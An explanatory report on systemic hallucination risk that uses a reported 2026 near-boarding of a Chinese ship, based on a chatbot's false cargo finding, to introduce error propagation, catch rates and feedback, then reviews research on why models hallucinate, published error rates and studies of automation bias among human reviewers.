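# Systemic Hallucination Risk: How AI Errors Spread Through Human Decisions and Automated Actions

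## How one false AI output can become a systemic failure

An AI hallucination is a model output that is plausible and presented as fact but is false or unsupported by its sources. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce hallucinations in the ordinary course of writing text, and many reach only the person who asked the question. Systemic hallucination risk arises when people or machines reuse a hallucination, act on it, or feed it back into the information used for later decisions. The harm then depends at least as much on the surrounding process as on the model.

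### The near-interception of a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The claim was false and came from a chatbot. CNN made the episode public on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

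*AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's special forces, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence originated with the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government databases and gave the wrong answer about the cargo.

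The analyst did not notice and used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, then sent it out. Nobody has reported that this step changed the finding itself, but it did change how the finding looked. A chatbot's answer on a screen invites at least some doubt, whereas military decision-makers are used to relying on documents in the standard format. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, also writes that the familiar layout apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

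Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to stop and board the ship. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence only shortly before the planned operation. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and halted the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

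Officials seem to have found the error by rereading the information they already had, without any new observation of the ship. If so, someone could have done the same check on the day the analyst got the chatbot's answer, when it would have taken some of one person's time. Aircraft were already in the air when officials did it. None of the three accounts includes a reason for the check, so it is unclear whether a routine procedure worked late or somebody happened to have doubts, which would reflect very differently on the process.

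### How far the evidence goes

All public knowledge of the case comes from one CNN story, so coverage in other outlets does not corroborate it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), for example, is a news agency's summary of that story. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, not all of whom confirmed every part of the account. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage in which CNN explains which sources told it what.

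| Part of CNN's account | Support |
|---|---|
| The US military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| The ship's real cargo | CNN could not determine it |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | Unclear |

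The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times reported that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, also did not immediately respond to questions.

Some details have already changed in the retelling. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the analyst discovers that AI had generated the report. In CNN's text, other officials discovered this, and the analyst was the report's author. This small slip changes who caught the mistake, which is what an assessor would most want to know.

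Without knowing what the cargo was, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot confused one kind of industrial part with another or made up the nuclear connection entirely. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reports that an official told CNN a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added.

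The near-boarding was serious, but the remark about a war is one person's judgment. It assumes that the boarding went ahead, China responded forcefully, and neither side backed down, none of which happened. The Maritime Executive expected that a boarding would almost certainly cause a significant diplomatic incident, but would lead to a broader conflict only in the wrong circumstances.

The case also doesn't show how often such errors occur. CNN's sources mentioned similar earlier errors, but the published summaries give no count of those errors or of the AI-assisted reports that were correct. The public learned of this near miss because somebody caught the error, and a false report that nobody questioned would not produce such a story.

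### The terms, applied to the case

A hallucination either contradicts a source the model was given or lacks support in any source. Suppose, for illustration, that the manifest listed water pumps and the chatbot returned "centrifuge parts." Anyone who compared the answer with the manifest would see the contradiction. If the manifest instead listed "machine parts" and no other document connected them with a nuclear program, the chatbot's answer would lack support. It would count as a hallucination even if the guess turned out to be right, because nobody had grounds to believe it. This second form is harder to catch because the reviewer has to establish that there is no supporting evidence. The public accounts do not settle which form the ship error took. Ynet reported that the chatbot identified the material incorrectly, while The Maritime Executive reported that it made up a conclusion, which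 is a stronger claim.

An erroneous output propagates when a later person, document, model or machine reuses it. In the ship case, the error passed from the chatbot to the analyst, then through AI again into a formatted report that reached the commanders. Along the way it lost its provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what anyone has done to it since. Officials learned that the finding came from a chatbot only when they looked into its source. Schuler points out that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require military systems to be traceable, but CNN found that different organizations used different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

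A check is any step, human or automatic, that can stop, correct or delay an output before someone uses it. The analyst's own reading of the answer was a check, and it failed. The officials' late look was a check, and it worked. The catch rate of a check is the share of the errors reaching it that it stops, and the residual error is what remains afterward. As a share of all outputs,

residual error = error rate × (1 − catch rate).

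In a hypothetical system where 2 percent of a model's outputs are wrong and reviewers stop 80 percent of those, four wrong outputs in every thousand get past review (0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004). The ship case is not enough to estimate the real rates, because it involved a single error, which one check missed and another stopped.

A decision loop is a repeated cycle in which information leads to a decision, the decision to an action, and the action's results to new information. Here the manifest and the signals intelligence were the information, the plan to intercept was the decision, and the launch of aircraft was the beginning of the action. The cycle stopped before it was complete. Otherwise, a boarding party would presumably have opened the holds, found no nuclear components and reported that back. This would have corrected the error, but only after an armed boarding of a Chinese ship. Many decision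 loops likewise correct errors only after the action, which offers little reassurance when the action is hard to undo.

A return path is a route by which the consequences of an output become input to the same model, its successors or its users. The boarding party's report would have been one. Return paths can help or harm, depending on what comes back. A process amplifies an error if each round or step leaves more of it than before, and damps it if each leaves less. In the simplest case, every round multiplies the number of errors by a constant *r*, so 100 errors become 100 × *r*ⁿ after *n* rounds. After ten rounds, that is about 620 errors if *r* = 1.2 and about 11 if *r* = 0.8. Real processes are rarely so regular, but the outcome often depends on whether *r* is above or below 1.

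The ship case shows no sign of amplification in this sense. One false claim entered the process and, as far as is known, reached the commanders without growing. The commitment of people and aircraft to acting on it grew at each step. The two kinds of growth are easy to confuse, and confusing them would lead to the wrong remedy, because slowing the growth of an error requires changing what gets copied or fed back, while limiting commitment requires a rule about how much anyone may do on the basis of an unverified claim.

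Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The analyst's conduct fits this description. It also fits a pattern that Defense One (2026) reports from research at the Wharton business school, where people relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender." But the analyst may have checked and failed to see the problem, or may have had no time to check. TechSpot's summary of CNN's reporting mentions mounting pressure on analysts to issue reports faster with AI. In an interview for China's state-run Global Times, Fudan University scholar Shen Yi also warned of speed taking precedence over verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). The newspaper has an obvious interest in publicizing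 an American embarrassment, but its expert and CNN's sources agree on this point.

The term fits the commanders badly. They apparently did not know that a machine had produced the finding, so they cannot have trusted it for that reason. They trusted the report's format and the colleague behind it. Training officers to be skeptical of chatbots would have helped little unless the report had been labeled as containing AI output.

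### What a hallucination is not

*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations from deliberate deception because they come from a system that predicts likely words without any intent to deceive. Whether AI models also deceive in some circumstances is a separate question. A reviewer can ask what a human informant would gain from lying, but a hallucination has no motive behind it, so the reviewer has to check the claim itself.

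When the input is wrong, the model faithfully passes on an error that was already in its source material. A much deadlier example comes from the same war. According to TechSpot, a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed 168 people, mostly children. Air Force Times reports that people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school was there. Early suspicion fell on AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame humans. If those accounts are right, a model that never hallucinated would not have prevented the strike, because the fault lay in an outdated record.

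The line between a hallucination and a wrong input is not always clear. Shao opens with a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao counts this as a hallucination, but one could equally call it a wrong input, since the claim had a source and the system's own error was to present a joke as a report. It is useful for designers to locate where the falsehood entered, because a false source needs to be corrected or removed, while a model that invents claims needs its output checked, however good its sources are.

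A software fault is a failure of a component to do what its designers specified. Engineers can often reproduce it, find the cause and repair it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how the US Navy shot down one of its own jets after a technical failure. Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours, and the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg wrongly believed that it was working. Two returning jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly." The account does not establish that a software bug caused the outage, but as in a software fault, a component had stopped doing its job. A language model that hallucinates is usually still doing what its training prepared it to do, which is to produce plausible text, so there may be no defect for an engineer to find and no alarm to go off.

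Still, people in both naval cases acted on a false picture that they had no particular reason to doubt. Much of what safety engineers know about that situation also applies to AI, regardless of where the false picture came from.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

Writers on AI errors use the word "systemic" for three different things, and the remedies differ enough that an assessor should keep them apart.

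In one sense of the term, a failure is systemic when a single error has a large effect. This happens when a false claim enters a process that turns claims into consequential actions, and no check stops it in time. The effect depends on how much the process allows one unverified statement to determine, so even a very small number of errors can be enough.

Systemic failure can also mean shared error, in which several people or systems make the same mistake because they depend on the same or similar models or data. Each instance may be minor, but together they can do harm. Shao mentions editing tools that introduced systematic terminology errors into academic work, which are trivial in one paper but a nuisance across a literature. People also lose independent opinions, since a second analyst who consults the same chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake and appear to confirm it.

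"Systemic" can also refer to feedback, in which an error re-enters the process that produced it and grows. Shao describes a possible loop of this kind, in which AI-generated inaccuracies pollute the data that developers use to train later models. Feedback can turn a low error rate into a high one over time, which neither a single large effect nor shared error does by itself.

The ship case was a near miss in which a single error could have had a large effect. The error propagated, because many people read copies of the same report leading up to one decision. The case does not show shared error, which would require other analysts to have drawn the same false conclusion from the same model in separate cases. CNN's sources mentioned other hallucinations, but the summaries do not indicate that those were the same mistake or came from the same system.

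The conditions for shared error may nonetheless be developing. A Pentagon memo from January 2026, which The Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN, set the goal of giving AI models to three million civilian and military personnel. The current variety of tools makes it less likely that everyone will make the same error, but different verification practices make it more likely that an error somewhere goes uncaught. If government chatbots are mostly copies of a few commercial models, the tools vary less than their number suggests.

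No one has reported feedback in this case either, but it is easy to see how it could have occurred. If the false report had gone into a database that the chatbot searches, the next analyst to ask about the ship might have received it as evidence. Two intelligence reports would then have agreed, both based on one invented finding.

### Questions for an assessor

Anyone judging or designing a process that uses AI outputs has to answer the following questions, roughly in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

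1. How often is the model wrong on this kind of task? A general accuracy score is a poor guide to cargo manifests.
2. What share of those errors do human reviewers stop, given the time they have and the polish of the text in front of them?
3. Through which steps does an error pass, and what does each step add to it or strip from it?
4. Do many users depend on the same models or data, so that they would fail together?
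5. Which return paths exist, and does each round strengthen the error or weaken it?
6. How much can happen before anyone is able to intervene?
7. Which checks are worth their cost, and where in the process do they belong?
8. Once an error has spread, who can find and correct every copy? Halting the operation against the ship did not in itself recall the report from everyone who had received it.
9. Could a failure of this process be catastrophic, and through what chain of events?
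10. How firm is the evidence behind each of these answers, and which of them are still guesses?

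## Estimating how often the model is wrong

An assessor needs the error rate for a particular model on a particular task, with the settings and sources it will have in use. Published benchmarks seldom provide that rate. Research into the causes of hallucination indicates which tasks are likely to have high error rates, and the assessor can estimate the actual rate by checking the model's output on a modest sample of real work.

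### Why models hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The resulting base model gives every possible statement some probability. The paper proves that this stage leads to false statements even if every training document is true.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's.

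The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Mix valid statements with an equal number of random plausible errors, and use the model as a judge, so that a statement passes if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model cannot separate true birthdays from false ones in this way, it also gives the false ones enough probability to write them. In simplified form,

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ.

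Here V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of possible wrong ones. This ratio is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small.

The misjudgment rate depends on how many of the facts are rare. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates how much the sample has missed entirely. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20 percent of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A base model should get at least about that share of the questions wrong.

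Other errors come from a poor fit between model and task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK." It processes chunks of text such as "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps, spells the word out and finds the one D. A newer model may well fix such errors. But no model can recall a cargo manifest that was not in its training data, so it has to read the manifest or respond that it lacks the information.

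The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know," and the tenth gave partial credit. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40. It gets 70 right and 30 wrong if it always guesses, but 60 right and none wrong if it abstains when unsure.

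| Scoring rule | Always guesses | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, 0 otherwise | 70 | 60 |
| As above, minus 1 per wrong answer | 40 | 60 |
| As above, minus 3 per wrong answer | −20 | 60 |

Under the first rule, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A threshold of 75 percent gives the penalty of 3 in the last row. (The paper prints 2, which does not fit its formula.) This part of their explanation is an argument about incentives. They did not train models under both rules to measure how many hallucinations the scoring causes.

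### What the impossibility theorems prove

Theorems prove that certain models must hallucinate, and some writers conclude from them that hallucination is inevitable. But the definitions in these theorems differ from everyday use.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the birthday result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). "Calibrated" means that probabilities match frequencies, as when it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on their framework, explains that a hallucination in this framework is any statement outside the range of documents from which the training data come. The framework has no separate notion of truth, so for a model that learns from Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia is a hallucination. The model also counts as hallucinating if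 it gives statements outside that range any probability above zero, even one in a trillion.

The 2025 paper does put a number on the errors, though only for base models and facts without a pattern. With at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* the number of wrong answers per question, and *N* the number of training examples. Take *s* = 20 percent, *E* = 364 and δ = 0. With 100 million examples the minimum error rate is about 18 percent, and with one million it is about 8 percent. A customer of a commercial model knows neither *s* nor *N* for the task at hand, and the product has been through post-training, which can change δ.

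Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that has a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, but it is not very useful. Other theorists they cite prove that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. These results are compatible with a practical error rate of 20 percent or of one in a million.

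### What the published rates count

Published figures for recent models measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on real conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, uses questions that the model must answer from memory. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the previous model's rankings on AA-Omniscience, a factual test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's card for the older Claude Mythos Preview, includes ECLeKTic, a test of factual knowledge across languages.

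| Test and model | What it counts | Search? | Abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations, GPT-6 Astra | Responses with any factual error; repeats of the flagged error | Not stated | No separate category | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Closed-book questions, Mythos 5.1 | Right and wrong answers, combined into a net score | No | Neither right nor wrong | More right and more wrong than Mythos 5; net score slightly lower, within error bars |
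| AA-Omniscience, Fable 5 | Correct recall; separately, wrong answers against abstentions | Apparently not, as a recall test | Better than a wrong answer on the second measure | 1st on recall, 15th on avoiding hallucination |
| ECLeKTic, Mythos Preview | Wrong answers | Unclear | Separate "unsure" category | 12.1% wrong, 55.2% unsure |

OpenAI warns against treating its figures as hallucination rates in production, because it deliberately chose conversations prone to hallucination. The figures are useful mainly for comparing two models on hard cases.

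Elsewhere, the error rate depends heavily on whether abstentions are counted. Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1 percent of the ECLeKTic questions. If every response that was neither wrong nor "unsure" was right, it answered only 44.8 percent of the questions and got 27 percent of those wrong. An assessor who multiplies an error rate by the number of outputs has to know whether that number includes abstentions.

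AA-Omniscience's second measure can mislead in the opposite way, because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. It counts how often the model gave a wrong answer, rather than refusing or admitting ignorance, when it lacked the right one. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2 scores 80 percent. Another that gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 45 scores 25 percent. The second model looks far better but gives almost twice as many wrong answers. Fable 5's 15th place therefore means that it tended to answer when it should have abstained, not that it was wrong more often than the models above it.

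Measured error rates can also depend on the test settings. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of Astra included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort," where effort means how much the model reasons before answering. A customer who chooses a faster, cheaper setting may get a different error rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, also told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

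### Why an average misleads

Even a well-documented average can hide where the errors occur. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times without search or other tools, and refusals counted as failures.

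The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model gets a single try right, and how often it would get all 16 tries right across a family of questions, with four tries at each question. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent when all 16 had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, fell from 91 to 63 percent.

These drops are large, but they would be larger if errors were independent from one try to the next. Gemini 4 Neon was right on 96.8 percent of single tries, so with independent errors it would get 16 in a row right only 59 percent of the time (0.968¹⁶). It did so 86 percent of the time, so its errors must have been concentrated on certain questions. The pattern is clearer in GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, which the researchers estimate would fail at least one of four tries on 2.5 percent of the questions and all four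 on 2.1 percent. Nearly all its errors were on questions that it almost always got wrong, so asking again would rarely have exposed them. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

An error rate of 2 percent can mean that every task carries a small risk of error, or that 2 percent of tasks nearly always fail. In the second case, an office that mainly handles those tasks will see an error rate far above 2 percent.

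People cannot easily guess in advance which tasks a model will get wrong. Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of wrong answers. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and were among their best at counting objects, where the models were weak. Small changes in wording or layout also affected whether the models answered correctly. When one of the 12 best models failed any of the four versions of a question, it usually failed only one, so success on one version is limited evidence about the next. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail that differed.

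These results do not give an error rate for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, which raises the measured error rates. The exam is better evidence of how errors are distributed than of how common they are.

It does fit the causes that Kalai and colleagues describe. A model makes more errors on rare facts and on questions unlike those it learned from than on topics its training data cover well. In many organizations, these are also the cases that matter most. For example, a manifest of unfamiliar machine parts is harder for the model to interpret than one of familiar goods, and more likely to reach a commander.

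The outputs that people act on can have a high error rate even if the model is equally reliable on every manifest. Suppose that one manifest in 10,000 really lists nuclear components. The model flags that one, but also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It is right 99.9 percent of the time, but about 10 of its 11 alarms are false. People launch aircraft only in response to alarms, so about 91 percent of the outputs they act on are wrong.

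### Making a local estimate

An organization can estimate its own rate with ordinary sampling.

1. Decide what counts as one output and what counts as an error. A report with one false claim among 20 is one wrong report out of one, but only one wrong claim out of 20.
2. Draw real tasks at random from the work the model will do, using the same settings and the same access to sources. Draw extra tasks from the unusual and high-stakes categories, which a simple random sample would barely touch.
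3. Trace each claim to its source and record whether the source supports it, contradicts it or is silent. Record abstentions separately. The person checking should not rely on the same model, which may repeat its own mistake.
4. Weight each error by what it would cost if somebody acted on it.
5. Report an interval for each category, along with the number of outputs checked.

Reviewers should check outputs that look right as closely as those that look wrong. Kelly and colleagues had a second AI model recheck answers that their automatic grader had marked wrong, and it judged only 3 percent of them possibly correct. That audit could not find wrong answers that the grader had marked correct. In a local estimate, such grading mistakes make the model look safer than it is.

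In the following invented example, a model produces 100,000 outputs a year, of which 5 percent are unusual cases and the rest are routine. Reviewers check 300 outputs of each type. An error takes one hour to repair in a routine case and 50 hours in an unusual one.

| | Routine | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per year | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors in 300 checks | 3 | 30 |
| Estimated error rate | 1% | 10% |
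| 95% interval | 0.3% to 2.9% | 7% to 14% |
| Expected errors per year | 950 | 500 |
| Expected cost in hours | 950 | 25,000 |

The overall error rate is only 1.45 percent, but the unusual cases account for 96 percent of the expected cost. A simple random sample of 300 would have contained about 15 unusual cases, with one or two errors among them.

If the reviewers find no errors in 300 independent outputs, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the chance that all 300 outputs are correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. More generally, after *n* independent checks with no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the "rule of three." To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 percent, an organization needs about 3,000 checks with no errors.

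Three hundred claims from 30 reports are not 300 independent checks, because a model that misreads a document may get several claims wrong at once. For the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between results on questions in the same family. If claims within a report had a correlation of 0.20, the usual correction for groups of ten would divide the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.20 = 2.8. The 300 claims would count as about 107 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 1 percent to 2.8 percent.

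An estimate also goes out of date when the model or its settings change, sometimes without the user choosing it. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because requests for it had begun going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistent accuracy was at least 18 percentage points lower at low effort than at its highest setting. An organization that switches to a cheaper setting therefore needs to estimate the error rate again from a new sample.

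## Measuring how many errors human reviewers stop

The catch rate is harder to estimate than the error rate because it depends on the reviewers as well as the model. Knowing that a system has a "human in the loop" is not enough to estimate it, since the phrase covers a reviewer who stops 10 percent of the errors as well as one who stops 90 percent. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase implies safety without showing what the human does or whether it has any effect.

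### Two forms of automation bias

A reviewer who follows wrong advice, as the analyst in the ship case did, makes an error of commission. Overlooking something because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission.

Omissions are easier to overlook because the output may contain nothing false. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts marked medical terms in clinical text, some with automated suggestions and some without. Those without suggestions found a median of 64 percent of compound terms, compared with 31 percent for those with suggestions. Everyone without suggestions marked "RV thrombus," a clot in the right side of the heart, but only 46 percent of those with suggestions did. A supervisor who checked only the marked terms would not have noticed the missing ones.

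### What makes reviewers miss errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. The extra work led people to accept more of the wrong figures, a result that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of automation bias. But it also led them to reject fewer of the right figures, and their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for those who didn't have to make corrections. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect.

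Time pressure can make reviewers' mistakes more serious. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7 percent of cases, wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

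People may trust a system too much because it has been accurate in the past. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The suggested rating was right for the first ten, then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. All the radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions, so the drop may come more from a general tendency to defer to suggestions than from those ten. Beck and colleagues varied the start, making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and found no effect on later checking. But people who already thought well of AI and automation accepted more wrong figures than skeptics did.

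Reviewers can also keep trusting an AI despite contrary evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians information that contradicted an AI's classifications, but the physicians did not use it to override the AI. In one of the two experiments, they failed to notice that the treatment they were assessing did not work at all.

Fluent presentation plausibly worsens automation bias too, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports a related effect: physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and most strongly when a language model's explanation came first. Citations may have a similar effect.

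### The dermatology study

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and cites passages to support its answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed the original choice.

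Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

CORA's assistance corrected 110 answers and made 23 correct answers wrong. To see when physicians relied on CORA appropriately, Chanda and colleagues looked at the cases where only the physician or only CORA was right. Appropriate reliance means taking CORA's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

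| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: took the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought a citation supported it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

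They still had good reason to pay attention to citations. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of questions where at least two of three physicians saw support in the citations, and on 65.8 percent of the rest. Because that support was a useful signal on average, it was also persuasive when CORA was wrong.

The most striking result comes from small groups. The 35 percent figure is based on 23 decisions, and its 95 percent interval runs from 17 to 53 percent. The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages more generously. The questions with plausible citations may also have been harder. Establishing cause would require an experiment that attaches different citations to the same wrong answer. Some of the overall gain may come from looking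 at the question a second time, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

The 65 percent in the last column overstates the catch rate because it leaves out the cases in which the physician and CORA were both wrong. The published counts imply 44 such cases, so CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 decisions. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34 percent. The questions that CORA got wrong were also harder for physicians, who on their own had been right in 48 of the 92 decisions, or 52 percent, compared with 73 percent where CORA was right.

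### Why other studies give different figures

Studies of automation bias report rates from a few percent to well over half. Much of the spread comes from what they divide by. In the dermatology study, wrong advice led physicians to abandon a right answer 17 times. (By subtraction, the other six spoiled answers came from cases where CORA was right, so the physicians dropped an answer that CORA shared.) Those 17 cases can produce very different rates:

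| Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 736 decisions | 2.3% |
| The 521 decisions in which the physician was right at first | 3.3% |
| The 48 in which the physician was right and CORA wrong | 35% |

The 7 percent that Rosbach and colleagues found, and the 6 to 11 percent they cite from earlier medical studies, appear closer in kind to the figures in the upper rows. That kind of rate falls when the AI is right more often, even if people are just as likely to follow it when it is wrong. In the identification task with AI advice in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate was 3.9 percent among West Point cadets and 9.0 percent among the general public. None of these figures can serve as the miss rate in the residual error formula.

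The comparison group also matters. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the group with sound recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound recommendations, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

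Because the researchers assigned the errors at random, this trial is better evidence of cause than the citation result. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so even trained physicians who could choose whether to use it were exposed to its mistakes. But the trial compared flawed advice with flawless advice and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better with no advice. All participants received the same training, so the trial also cannot show how much the training helped. In a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, accuracy warnings beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points, so the size of the loss depends partly on the interface.

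Catch rates also vary with the kind of error. Participants in the emissions experiment corrected 82 percent of figures with wrong digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 percent of those that broke the definitions on the screen. The same people, using the same tool, did much worse when they had to understand a rule to find the error than when they could find it by looking.

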